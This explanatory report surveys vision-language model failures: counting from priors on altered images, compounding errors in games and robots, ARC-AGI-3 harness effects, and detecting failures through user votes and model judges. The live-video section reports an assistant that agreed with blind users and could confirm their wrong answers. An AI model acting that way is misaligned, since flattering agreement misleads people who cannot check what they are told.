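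Blurring everything except the counted parts makes the subject harder to recognise. The improvement suggests that recognising the subject causes some of the errors. It can't show how many, because the sharp parts often reveal the subject anyway. For example, a scaly leg with claws suggests a bird even when the rest is blurred.

The warning to count only what they could see raised the models' average accuracy to 53.8%, while people's scores barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.8%. The printed average changes for blurring and for the warning are identical, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Either way, the models can evidently count better than they do when asked an ordinary question. Vo and colleagues' similar instruction to ignore prior knowledge added 1.9 points.

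Alzahrani and colleagues tested reasoning on a small and a large version of both Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, allowing up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of text) per answer. They ran each model only once, with randomly sampled answers, so the 3.8-point gain across the four models is a rough estimate.

The last test concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the vectors it has received. For each image vector j, the model calculates a score z_j and turns the scores into weights:

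weight_j = exp(z_j) ÷ Σ_k exp(z_k)

Qwen3-VL-8B gave the counted parts 35% more weight when it answered correctly, and Gemma 3 4B gave them 20% more. This is only a correlation, so Alzahrani and colleagues increased the weight directly. They added log(α) to each counted part's score z_j, with α set to 2 or 3, which multiplies exp(z_j) by α. Because the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1, doubling raises a region with 5% of the weight to 0.10 ÷ 1.05, or about 9.5%. In some settings, they also blocked attention to the rest of the image. They did this only in the 5% to 10% of attention units that already concentrated most on the right region.

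Accuracy rose in all 14 open models, although the intervention gave them no new information. This supports the idea that they had evidence they weren't using. But the figures are for the best of 12 settings for each model, and choosing the best produces some gain by luck alone. For Gemma 4 31B, the gain was five images out of 554. The method also needs someone to mark the counted parts by hand, so it can help diagnose the problem but can't fix it in a chatbot.

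None of these changes closes much more than a tenth of the 42-point gap between ordinary and counterfactual images. Together with the probe, they make a good case that recognition triggers a remembered answer and that some of the evidence against it goes unused, but they leave most of the error unexplained. Alzahrani and colleagues didn't combine the changes, so it is unclear whether the effects would add up.

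### Reasoning, zooming and pointing

The strongest models of late 2026 can reason at length before answering, and many products let them crop an image or run code on it, but these tests mostly left out those abilities. Only two of the 16 models in CounterCount, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, are closed, and both answered without reasoning. Their scores are fair evidence about quick answers, but not about the best that current products can do.

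Older results on reasoning are mixed. In Vo and colleagues' tests, reasoning models' accuracy rose to about 40% as their reasoning grew longer, then fell, as it did on some other still-image tasks. The models chose how long to reason and may have reasoned longest about the hardest questions, so the fall doesn't prove that extra reasoning made them less accurate. The expected wrong answer became steadily rarer as reasoning grew longer, even where accuracy was falling, so longer reasoning moved the models away from the prior without always leading them to the right number. GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues added later, scored 30.7% overall, with 84.7% on missing chess pieces but only 4.8% on counting legs.

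Image tools help only if the model uses them. When Vo and colleagues tested o4-mini on the ChatGPT website, where it could crop and zoom into images, its accuracy rose from 23.2% to 25.1%. It used the tools on only about 30% of the questions. It got 51.6% of those right, though it may have chosen questions where zooming was likely to work. On questions about animals, it scored only 8.3% even with the tools.

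*PriVE-Bench*, a newer benchmark introduced in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), gives models crops, enlarged views and outlines instead of leaving them to choose whether to look closer. The image, question and marking stay the same. Crops and enlargements helped the closed models rely on the picture, but they had little effect on several open models or made them worse. The open models' difficulty therefore isn't only a failure to ask for a closer view.

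Pointing works better for some subjects. Molmo, an open model, can mark each object's coordinates before giving a total. When Molmo-72B did this, it correctly counted the legs of Vo and colleagues' altered animals 90.1% of the time. Moondream-2B, a tiny model whose counting mode always returns a list of points, reached 74.4%. With one point per leg, the total is the length of the list, so the model is less likely to give a remembered number. But the method depends on finding every item, and Molmo-72B scored only 9.5% on the altered logos when it pointed.

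Further training can also weaken a particular prior. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes training two small Qwen2.5-VL models on simple computer drawings of birds and normally four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs. The models' accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%. Gains on the other subjects were smaller and less consistent, so the models had not learned to check numbers in general.

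Larger models don't reliably solve the problem either. In Vo and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the expected wrong answer more often than the 7B version (68% against 53%). Larger models did better in most of the newer families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, but worse in Gemma 3.

The strongest models with reasoning and tools switched on probably do better than the 49.5% average on CounterCount. How much better is hard to predict, because reasoning added only a few points for the open models and tools helped some models much more than others. A fair test would show those models the same pairs of images twice, once with reasoning and tools on and once with both off, and record how often they used the tools.

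### Stock counts, defect checks and other real requests

Pictures such as a rabbit with four ears are rare in ordinary use, so a score of 49.5% on them is almost no guide to a chatbot's overall accuracy. They test whether a model counts what is in the picture or recalls what is normal. A picture of a normal dog can't show this, because counting its legs and recalling how many legs dogs have both give four. The answers differ only when something is unusual, and people often ask for a count because they suspect something unusual.

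The problem extends beyond counting. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports accuracy of 93.3% on the direction of objects in real images and 45.9% when the direction contradicted what the model had learned to expect. For the position of one object relative to another, the figures were 83.2% and 41.2%. So a model might misreport the direction of a part that someone has fitted backwards.

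Defect checks are the clearest practical case. Suppose a furniture maker photographs a bracket that should have four screws and asks how many are in place. If one is missing, the right answer contradicts what the model expects, and the evidence is an empty hole. The models in CounterCount gave the canonical count about two-thirds of the time for this kind of change. The rate for brackets could be quite different, since few models will have a strong expectation about a particular product, but a prompt that states the normal number might create one. To reveal the problem, the maker would need to test the model on photos of brackets with screws missing, because "four" would be right for every good bracket.

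A regular arrangement can create an expectation even for things the model has never seen. Vo and colleagues tested this with grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a symmetrical pattern, except in one cell. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly 22.4% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers matched the pattern. A blister pack with one empty pocket or a tray of parts with one gap has a similar structure, although real objects may be easier to make out than small marks in a grid.

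Counting the items in a product display is one of the tasks that Ye and colleagues found in Copilot conversations. Both causes of miscounting can affect stock counts like this. On a shelf with 38 loose jars, the main risk is that the model loses track and gives a number it often gives. On a pallet that normally holds 24 boxes, it may also give the number for a full pallet. GPT-5.4 came within 10% of the true number in 70.5% of Chapus and colleagues' videos, which may be good enough for estimating the size of a crowd but not for finding two missing jars.

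The wording of the request can affect accuracy. When questions began with "Count", the two Molmo models pointed at the items 63% of the time and had an accuracy of 45%. When questions began with "How many", they pointed 39% of the time and had an accuracy of 29%. For the five commercial models in the same study, the wording changed accuracy by about one percentage point. A user who needs an exact count can ask the model to mark each item on the photo, which makes it easier to find a missed jar or a box counted twice.

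## Games, robots and live video: when the model's actions change what it sees

In nearly all the tests so far, the model's answer had no effect on the next image. A model that miscounted a dog's legs got the same next photo as one that counted them correctly. In conversations and games, the model's answer can change what it sees next. Suppose someone photographs the back of a router and asks a chatbot where the cable from the wall should go. If the chatbot names the wrong socket, the next photo shows a cable in the wrong place, and the conversation now contains the chatbot's bad advice. Pictures of correctly connected routers are common on the web, but this combination of picture and conversation is probably rare.

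Let x_t be the input at step t and a_t the model's answer or action. The next input depends on everything before it:

x_{t+1} ~ P(x | x_1, a_1, …, x_t, a_t)

In games, robotics and live video, a model's own errors can shift the data it receives, whereas a new camera or a new recycling rule shifts the data from outside. Two models that start the same game soon receive different images because they take different actions, so a test that replays recorded conversations can evaluate only the next reply.

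### Small errors over many steps

Errors accumulate over the steps of a task as they do over the values read from a chart. With T independent steps, a probability p of getting each one right and no way to recover from an error,

P(success) = p^T

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

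A model that usually finishes a 50-step task can be only four percentage points more accurate per step than one that almost never finishes, a difference that might look minor on a benchmark of single questions.

The formula is too pessimistic for a model that can repair its mistakes. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step and r the share of errors that the model notices and repairs. Ignoring the extra steps that repairs take,

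P(success) = (1 − ε(1 − r))^T

A model that makes an error on 5% of steps but repairs 90% of those errors completes 78% of 50-step tasks, compared with 61% for a model that makes an error on only 1% of steps but never repairs any.

The formula can also be too optimistic, because one error may make the next more likely. Many game and robot systems learn by imitation, which means that they train on recordings of an expert and learn to copy the expert's action in each situation. Experts rarely get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get out of it. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Suppose the system errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert reaches. The chance that its first error comes at step t is then at most ε. After that error, it may face situations unlike any in its training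 data, and in the worst case it errs at every remaining step. The expected number of errors is therefore at most

Σ_t ε × (T − t + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) / 2

Ross and Bagnell give the simpler limit εT². Both limits grow with the square of the task's length. With ε at 1% and 50 steps, the sum is 12.75 errors, compared with 0.5 if the error rate had stayed at 1%. This is a worst case, and a system that returns to familiar situations will do much better.

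Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The partly trained system acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches, and these examples are added to the training data. With this method, the limit grows only in proportion to T if the expert could recover quickly from the system's errors. Reinforcement learning also gives a model practice in situations that its own actions produce, which may partly explain its advantage in Chu and colleagues' card and street tests.

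### What helps a model over several steps

*VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in 17 environments, including mazes, jigsaws, sliding blocks and a simulated robot arm. At each step, the model received an image and a short text message about its last action. It had 20 steps in most easy versions and 30 in the hard ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in 46.6% of the easy attempts and 26.0% of the hard ones.

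In many failures, the models didn't correct their errors. Some kept moving into a wall after receiving a message that they had hit it. Others kept rotating an object by the same angle instead of making smaller turns as it approached the target, or stopped before reaching the goal. For most models, successful attempts typically took only three to five steps, which is partly unavoidable because the easiest tasks also take the fewest steps.

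To find out what was holding the models back, Wang and colleagues changed one condition at a time for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two large open models:

- **History.** Keeping up to about four turns of the conversation improved average results in four environments, while keeping all of it made them worse. The effect varied a good deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro used a long history well in flat mazes but did worse with it on sliding blocks.
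- **Text feedback.** All four models did worse on average without messages such as the one about hitting a wall. They often couldn't tell from two images that a move had failed.
- **Text instead of images.** When keyboard characters replaced the pictures, GPT-5 succeeded three to four times as often in most of the tasks tested. Its main difficulty there was reading the image. The open models did poorly either way.
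- **A picture of the goal.** This helped overall, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse at two of the five tasks, often stopping while the picture was visibly wrong. Asked whether the starting image and the goal looked exactly the same, Gemini wrongly answered yes for 80% and 57% of the pairs from those two tasks.

The last result shows how a perceptual error can keep useful information from helping. A model that can't distinguish its current position from the goal may stop before reaching the goal.

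The training experiments are relevant to Ross and Bagnell's argument. In one task, the model had to move a matchstick onto a target without knowing how far each command would move it. A small Qwen model trained on demonstrations with three approximate moves towards the target succeeded 32.9% of the time. When the demonstrations instead had two small test moves before the final one, it succeeded 70.0% of the time. These demonstrations show the model how to find out what its commands do, as well as how to finish. In a similar task with 3D objects, a model that had learned from the exploratory demonstrations got worse after further training on the plain ones, so more training alone doesn't explain the gain in that task.

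### Thousands of unfamiliar games

Seventeen environments are a small sample, and researchers designed all of them for testing. *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PlaySuite, a benchmark of 5,734 games by independent developers, taken from the websites itch.io and PyWeek. The model receives the raw screen image and any instructions the developer supplied, and replies with key presses and mouse movements.

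The games have no common score, so another model rates progress from a video of each attempt, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (completed). A rating of 2, "partial", requires only a higher score or a new area or level. Of the fourteen open models tested, Qwen3-Omni reached a rating of 2 most often when it received no history, in 19.5% of attempts on itch.io games and 37.0% on PyWeek games. The automatic rating was within one point of a person's rating 90.4% of the time, and two people's ratings were that close 93.0% of the time. Agreement within one point is a lenient test on a five-point scale, but it suggests the automatic ratings are nearly as consistent as human ones.

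In one attempt, Gemma 3 correctly located a spike and an enemy but placed a coin on the wrong side of the screen. It also identified the arrow keys as the controls given in the instructions, yet kept pressing "d", which had no effect. None of the steps was difficult, but the model never corrected itself when it made no progress.

On average, the models tested in PlaySuite did best with no record of their previous actions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mean rating on itch.io games fell from 0.82 to 0.41 when three past steps were included, but Gemma 4 26B's rose from 0.71 to 1.02, the highest of all. A record of failed moves can help a model try something different, but it can also lead the model to repeat them.

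Varghese and colleagues describe the games as largely out of distribution because they are obscure, but acknowledge that the games and their code are public, so some may have been in the training data. All fourteen models are open and most are small, so the scores don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

### From five Mario levels to other games

Training on one game can help with others. In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to play *Super Mario Land* from single images of the screen. They first fine-tuned it on about 5,000 images that OpenAI's o3 had annotated with descriptions, reasoning and actions, then used reinforcement learning on the first five levels. The reward at each turn was the distance Mario moved forward, and attempts often needed more than 100 turns.

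On those five levels, average progress rose from 270 to 1,512 units, out of the roughly 2,316 needed to finish a level. The best model without this training, GLM-4.6V, reached 513, and GPT-5.4 reached 310. Nearly all the improvement came from reinforcement learning, since the model reached only 262 after fine-tuning alone.

The gains were much smaller away from the starting points used in training:

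| Test | Improvement over the original model |
|---|---|
| Five training levels, from the start | 459% |
| Hand-picked positions in the training levels | 32.2% |
| Hand-picked positions in five other levels | 41.5% |
| *Super Mario Bros.*, 32 levels | 23.1% |

In the second row, the model played levels it had practised extensively, but from positions chosen independently of its own play. The drop from 459% to 32.2% would be expected if the model had become good mainly at the situations its own play usually produced. The comparison is rough, though, because the chosen positions may have been harder or closer to the end of the level.

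The five other levels were not used in the reinforcement learning, but they did appear elsewhere in training, because the 5,000 annotated images came from walkthrough videos of all ten levels. *Super Mario Bros.* is therefore the cleaner test of transfer, although it has the same hero and many of the same rules. Shi and colleagues also checked for side effects and found little change on three general image benchmarks.

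### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. The player must discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. Before the benchmark's release in March 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. Leading AI models scored under 1%.

The score is based on how many actions the model takes on each completed level, compared with the median for people who completed it, not on the share of games solved. Using the same number earns 100%, using more earns partial credit, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count more. People can score poorly too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average human tester's score on the public games at 48%.

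Models improved very quickly on the games that ARC Prize doesn't publish:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | Under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard one lets a model keep the notes it chooses to write, while the adapted one uses the developer's own tools to preserve the model's private reasoning between actions and condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapted set-up at every reasoning-effort setting, including none, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard one. Keeping earlier conclusions evidently helped more than thinking longer before each action.

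OpenAI found the same with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official software at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the game repeatedly, and could misunderstand it each time.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which test conditions are fair. OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings of its real products. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI has an interest in the answer, but its figures are probably a better guide to what its customers get. The standard set-up gives every model the same conditions, though it may penalise a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning.

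The choice of set-up can even change which model leads. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard set-up, and another post on the same blog, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores that doesn't name the set-up, GPT-6.2 leads Claude by 100% to 97.7%.

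These scores are weak evidence about vision. The official software sent GPT-5.6 Sol each screen as a text grid, with a number for each cell's colour. ARC Prize's account of GPT-6 Astra doesn't specify the format, but the later scores probably come from text grids too. A perfect score shows that a model can work out unfamiliar rules and act on them efficiently, which is a major advance, but a model that can do this from text may not be able to do it from a picture.

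### Images, memory and a second look

Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, tested whether models could play the same games from images. VISTA is a *harness*, the software that passes information between a model and its environment. It contains no trained model of its own. Han and colleagues began with the official harness and improved it step by step, always using GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games:

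| Harness | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Text grids | 13.33 |
| Official, with pictures | Images | 47.32 |
| More actions and time | Images | 51.66 |
| Continuous conversation, condensed when too long | Images | 65.82 |
| Two files of notes | Images | 70.05 |
| Stored images that the model can reopen and enlarge | Images | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values for chosen pixels | Images | 99.00 |

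Switching from text to images produced the largest single gain, but that doesn't prove that the model understands pictures better than numbers. Images may have helped partly by leaving more room for history. A text grid of 64 × 64 cells takes about 4,000 tokens, and the image takes about 308. The official harness kept at most 175,000 characters of history, enough for roughly 43 text grids, and a single action could produce several. When Han and colleagues put text grids into the finished harness, the model scored about as well as it did with images, although it used more than twice as many tokens.

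The other large gain, 24 points, came from letting the model reopen earlier screens. In one game, after the board reset, the model retrieved four images from the previous 22 turns to reconstruct the map. In another, it enlarged three small blocks about 13 times to see which side of each had a purple mark. In an ordinary conversation, a model can't correct a misreading this way if the software has already removed the old image. The final five points came from reading colour values as numbers, so the score before that gain, 94.10, is a better measure of how well the model plays by sight.

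With VISTA, Claude Opus 5 scored 100 and used 57.4% fewer actions than first-time human players. It scored 40.68 in the official harness, though the two runs used somewhat different reasoning settings. GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model, scored 66.93 with VISTA, so VISTA doesn't remove the differences between models.

The games' flat blocks of colour are much easier to see than most photographs. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 84.12 when the same games were drawn in 3D. On a separate set of 39 still-image puzzles, which involved solving mazes or tracing tangled lines, the harness let the model look more closely and raised its accuracy from 41.0% to 63.2%, but the model still often lost track of the line.

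The public games were released before the models, so Han and colleagues can't rule out that the games were in the training data. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the whole result, since the same model scored 13.33 on the same games with the official harness. Chatbot users normally see only the model's name, and a company could change how its app stores and trims old images without changing that name. Such a change could considerably affect the app's accuracy.

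### Robots

A robot's mistakes can be harder to undo than mistakes in a game. If a robot arm knocks a cup off the table, the next image shows an empty table, and the model can't undo the mistake by rereading earlier images. The recovery rate r in the earlier formula is therefore probably lower for some physical tasks than for puzzles with an undo button.

VisGym includes a simulated arm that has to pick up an object and move it. A common failure was to keep moving the arm in the same wrong direction, even though each new image could have shown the mistake. General-purpose models have since become better at controlling robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested such models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, with a sampling error of about ten points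 either way.

A success rate like this doesn't measure how reliable each decision was. If the model can't recover from mistakes, a 61% success rate could come from one model making 50 decisions at 99% reliability or another making ten at about 95%. Doubling the number of decisions in each model's task would lower both success rates to about 37%, but on a new 50-decision task, the first model would succeed 61% of the time and the second 8%. Simulation also leaves out some of the shifts that a real robot faces, such as a dirty camera or a worn joint.

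### Errors carried from one turn to the next

In a chat about a single photo, a misreading in the first reply becomes part of the input for the second. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* by placing a false statement about the image in an earlier turn and then asking a related question. The open models' performance fell by at least 31%, even though the image contradicting the statement was still available.

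Those models are old, and the researchers supplied conversations that contained errors, so the figure doesn't show how often the problem occurs in normal use. A simple example shows why a benchmark of separate questions would miss it. Suppose a model answers the first question about a photo correctly 90% of the time. It then answers the second correctly 90% of the time if the first answer was right, but only 60% of the time if it was wrong:

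0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%

Overall, the loss is only three points compared with asking the second question on its own, but the loss is 30 points for the one user in ten who received a wrong first answer.

Users can give the kind of feedback that helped in VisGym, for example by replying that the router's socket is yellow, not blue. They can also start a new conversation with the same photo, which removes the earlier mistake from the input along with any useful information from the old conversation. Both remedies require the user to notice the error, which is difficult for someone who relies on the chatbot to see.

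### Live video

A live video assistant has to respond while the scene keeps changing, but most game tests don't require this. PlaySuite, for example, pauses the game while the model chooses its next action, so slow models aren't penalized. In its main test, the model acted about once every three seconds of game time. Increasing this to three times a second on the PyWeek games raised the average rating only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.93, which suggests that acting too infrequently wasn't the main cause of failure there.

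The delay can matter more on a street. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about four metres in three seconds, so a correct description of the pavement ahead may be out of date by the time the person hears it. The assistant's directions also change where the person walks and points the camera, and a wrong turn can leave the next landmark out of view.

In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance for People who are Blind or Visually Impaired* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025), eight blind or visually impaired people used ChatGPT's voice and video mode, released in late 2024, for tasks such as finding objects and recognising landmarks in unfamiliar places. The assistant was useful when the scene stayed still but didn't give the continuous descriptions people needed when things were moving. It made errors about distance and position, described things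 that weren't there, and sometimes responded as if the user could see.

The assistant also tended to agree with its users, so it may confirm a wrong answer when they ask for confirmation. This weakens one of the main ways of correcting errors. The study had only eight participants and used an early version of the product, so it can identify kinds of failure but can't show how common they are now. The participants still found the visual information useful as a supplement to their usual ways of getting around, which didn't depend on the assistant.

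## Detecting failures in live traffic

A person who relies on a chatbot to see usually can't report that it has misread a picture, so the developer has to find many failures without a complaint. The developer can do this by monitoring *production traffic*, the conversations that real users have with a released model. It works out which conversations it may use, grades a sample, watches for sudden changes, has people review suspicious cases and fixes the cause. Pictures make nearly all of these steps harder. For example, if a chatbot answers that the dose on a medicine label is 10 mg, nobody can tell from the text alone whether the dose on the label is 10 mg or 100 mg.

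### Which conversations to check

Privacy rules limit which conversations can be checked for failures. If a company monitored failures with the same exclusions used for OpenAI's usage figures and in Ye and colleagues' Copilot study, it would miss many photos of homework and invoices.

Pictures are also harder to anonymise than text. A photo of a pill bottle may show a patient's name, a pharmacy's address and a face reflected in a window. Software can blur these details, but the grader may need some of them. For example, the answer to "Is this my prescription?" depends on the name.

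*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024), the best-documented public collection, contains 230,000 conversations between users and 45 VLMs, collected from February to September 2024 on a free website for comparing models. Visitors had to agree that the site could store and publish their conversations. Before the release, the researchers removed anything in which Google's software found a human face or other identifying details, so the collection offers little evidence about how models handle photos of people. Chou and colleagues say it also underrepresents medical uses and visual assistance. Ye and colleagues worked from written summaries instead, which protects users better but makes it impossible to check an answer against the picture.

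The developer then has to decide how many conversations to grade. Suppose that a failure occurs in a fraction p of them. The chance that a random sample of n contains no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A thousand conversations without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 0.3% but are compatible with a rate of one in a thousand. A developer needs 30,000 conversations without a failure to rule out a rate of one in 10,000.

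This bound applies to the whole mix of traffic, not to each kind of picture. If medicine labels make up 0.5% of the traffic, a sample of 1,000 contains about five of them. Five correct answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% (3/n is too crude for so small a sample). A developer who cares about labels should sample more of them, then weight each group by its share of traffic when calculating the overall rate, as in the receipts example. This requires sorting the conversations by what the pictures show, because a question such as "How many of these do I need?" could be about anything.

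Sorting and grading also take more computation with images. The receipt photo in the first section became about 1,500 patches after shrinking, while the question about it might be a dozen words long.

### What user votes measure

Users' own reactions are the cheapest evidence of failure. In VisionArena, 30,000 of the conversations are *battles*, in which two anonymous models answer the same question and the user votes for the better answer. To turn such votes into scores, Chou and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. Each model m has a strength β_m, and the chance that A beats B is

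P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of 0.5 gives 62%. A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. The method can also compare models that were never paired. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the strengths imply that A would beat C about 78% of the time. The method assumes that one number can describe a model. A model that writes good captions but fails at homework would get a score that depends on how many caption and homework requests the voters sent.

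Voters also respond to style. Chou and colleagues therefore extended the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ · z))

Here z lists the differences between the two answers in features such as length and formatting, and γ measures how strongly each feature attracts votes. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.27 overall, 0.19 for homework and 0.46 for captions. If two models were equally strong, an answer one unit longer on the normalised scale would win 55% of the homework votes and 61% of the caption votes. After the correction, models with unusually long answers, such as InternVL2 and Reka Flash, fell in the rankings. The corrected score still doesn't measure accuracy, and the correction can penalise a model whose longer answers contain more useful information.

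In Chou and colleagues' study, experts judged 100 battles that users had also voted on. With ties left out, users agreed with experts 72% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WILDVISION*, found 72.5% agreement on 100 samples from a similar website with 8,076 votes. Users therefore seem to agree with experts almost as often as experts agree with each other, although a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about nine points. Chou and colleagues' experts were also stating a preference, so their agreement with users doesn't show that either group picked the correct answer.

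People who ask what a picture shows often don't know the answer. If a walker photographs a mushroom and the chatbot confidently names the wrong species, the reply looks just as helpful as a correct one. Users of Chou and colleagues' site, who compare two answers in each "battle", voted that both were bad in 31% of homework battles but only 11% of caption battles. Chou and colleagues suggest that models are better at captions. Homework errors may also be easier to notice, because a student can check a solution or look it up. In a battle, the user may also see the two answers contradict each other, whereas an ordinary chat shows only one answer.

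The requests people vote on can also differ from those in everyday use. In VisionArena, people chatting with a single model sent more homework, code and diagrams, while battles, where people vote, contained more captions, humour and creative writing. Chou and colleagues think that people in single-model chats were more often getting free help with daily tasks.

Other reactions, such as corrections and retries, don't require a vote, but they need careful counting. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a score for AI agents that at first measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model earned no credit for getting things right the first time, and making more mistakes gave it more chances to pass. In September 2026 the site began to score every turn it could judge. Developers who count complaints about image answers have a similar problem unless they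 also count the answers that drew none.

### Public vision leaderboards

The website behind VisionArena is now called Arena and still ranks VLMs by votes. LMSYS's *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024) reported 17,429 votes from the vision leaderboard's first two weeks. LMArena's *Vision Arena* (2025) had 532,681 votes by October 2025, and Arena (2026) had 694,202 votes on 102 models by March 2026. Models added in October 2026 include GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

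In the March ranking, the top four models scored 1288, 1279, 1278 and 1274, with margins of 8 to 13 points, so their order was uncertain. The scores use the Elo scale from chess, which is the Bradley-Terry curve in different units:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(R_A − R_B)/400)

The leader is 14 points ahead of the fourth-placed model and would win 52% of the battles between them. Even the tenth-placed model, 43 points behind, would win 44% of its battles with the leader. Most users would hardly notice the difference between neighbouring ranks.

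Some votes are weak evidence of how well a model handles images. In September 2025 Arena discovered that its vision data included requests to create images, sent to models that could not generate them, and removed these requests from the calculation. That month it also began to discard votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In May 2026 it corrected for two biases in battles that had begun as ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its company had also made the model that wrote the earlier replies.

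Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies had tested several private versions of a model on the site and released only the best result. They counted 27 from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. With ten equal versions and a standard error of five points, the best score will on average be about eight points too high, close to the gap between first and second place in March. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary if the model was first tested anonymously, until enough new votes arrive after its release.

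Leaderboards with known answers avoid the problems of voting, but they cover fewer kinds of request. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 tasks on scientific images, each run three times. The best model in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 103 tasks (64%) right all three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, although Claude used its tools for inspecting images and running code 3.6 times as often as GPT. Current models therefore still misread some difficult images, even when they examine them at length.

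### Models as judges

Because votes are scarce and are weak evidence of correctness, developers also use a *judge*, a model that grades another model's answers. Judges can closely reproduce leaderboard rankings. Chou and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 16 models' answers to 500 prompts from VisionArena, and the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the public leaderboard.

Finding individual failures is harder. Lu and colleagues compared GPT-4V's verdicts with users' votes in their own data. When the only options were the left or right answer, GPT-4V agreed with users 78% of the time. When it could also declare a tie or call both answers bad, agreement fell to 57%. It had trouble recognising that both answers were bad, partly because it sometimes failed on those examples too. Such errors may average out in a ranking of models, but a monitoring system most needs to find the cases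 where both answers are bad.

Some judges barely use the picture. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, asked models which of two answers people had preferred, first with the image and then without it:

| Judge | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3% | 62.5% |

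These scores are for one benchmark. On another, designed to be difficult, the same three judges scored 2.5 to 4 points lower without the image.

The judges favoured answers with more facts, explanation or context. In one example, a user asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly states that the photo doesn't show the name, and the other gives an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked directly, recognised that the photo didn't contain the answer.

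The published figures imply that GPT-4o agreed with people about 85% of the time when they had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26% when they had preferred the less informative one. The less informative answer won in only 32% of the pairs, so the overall score didn't reflect most of the problem. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the judges' accuracy was around 55%, slightly better than guessing. Length explains only part of the gap, which shrank from 59 to 45 percentage points for GPT-4o when Zou and colleagues made the answers equally long.

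They also tested a remedy in which the judge first uses the image to correct both answers and then compares the originals with its corrected version. This improved accuracy by up to 9.8 points. The remedy can't help when the judge makes the same visual mistake as the model it is grading. For example, a judge biased toward counting four legs on every dog may approve the answer "four" for a dog with five.

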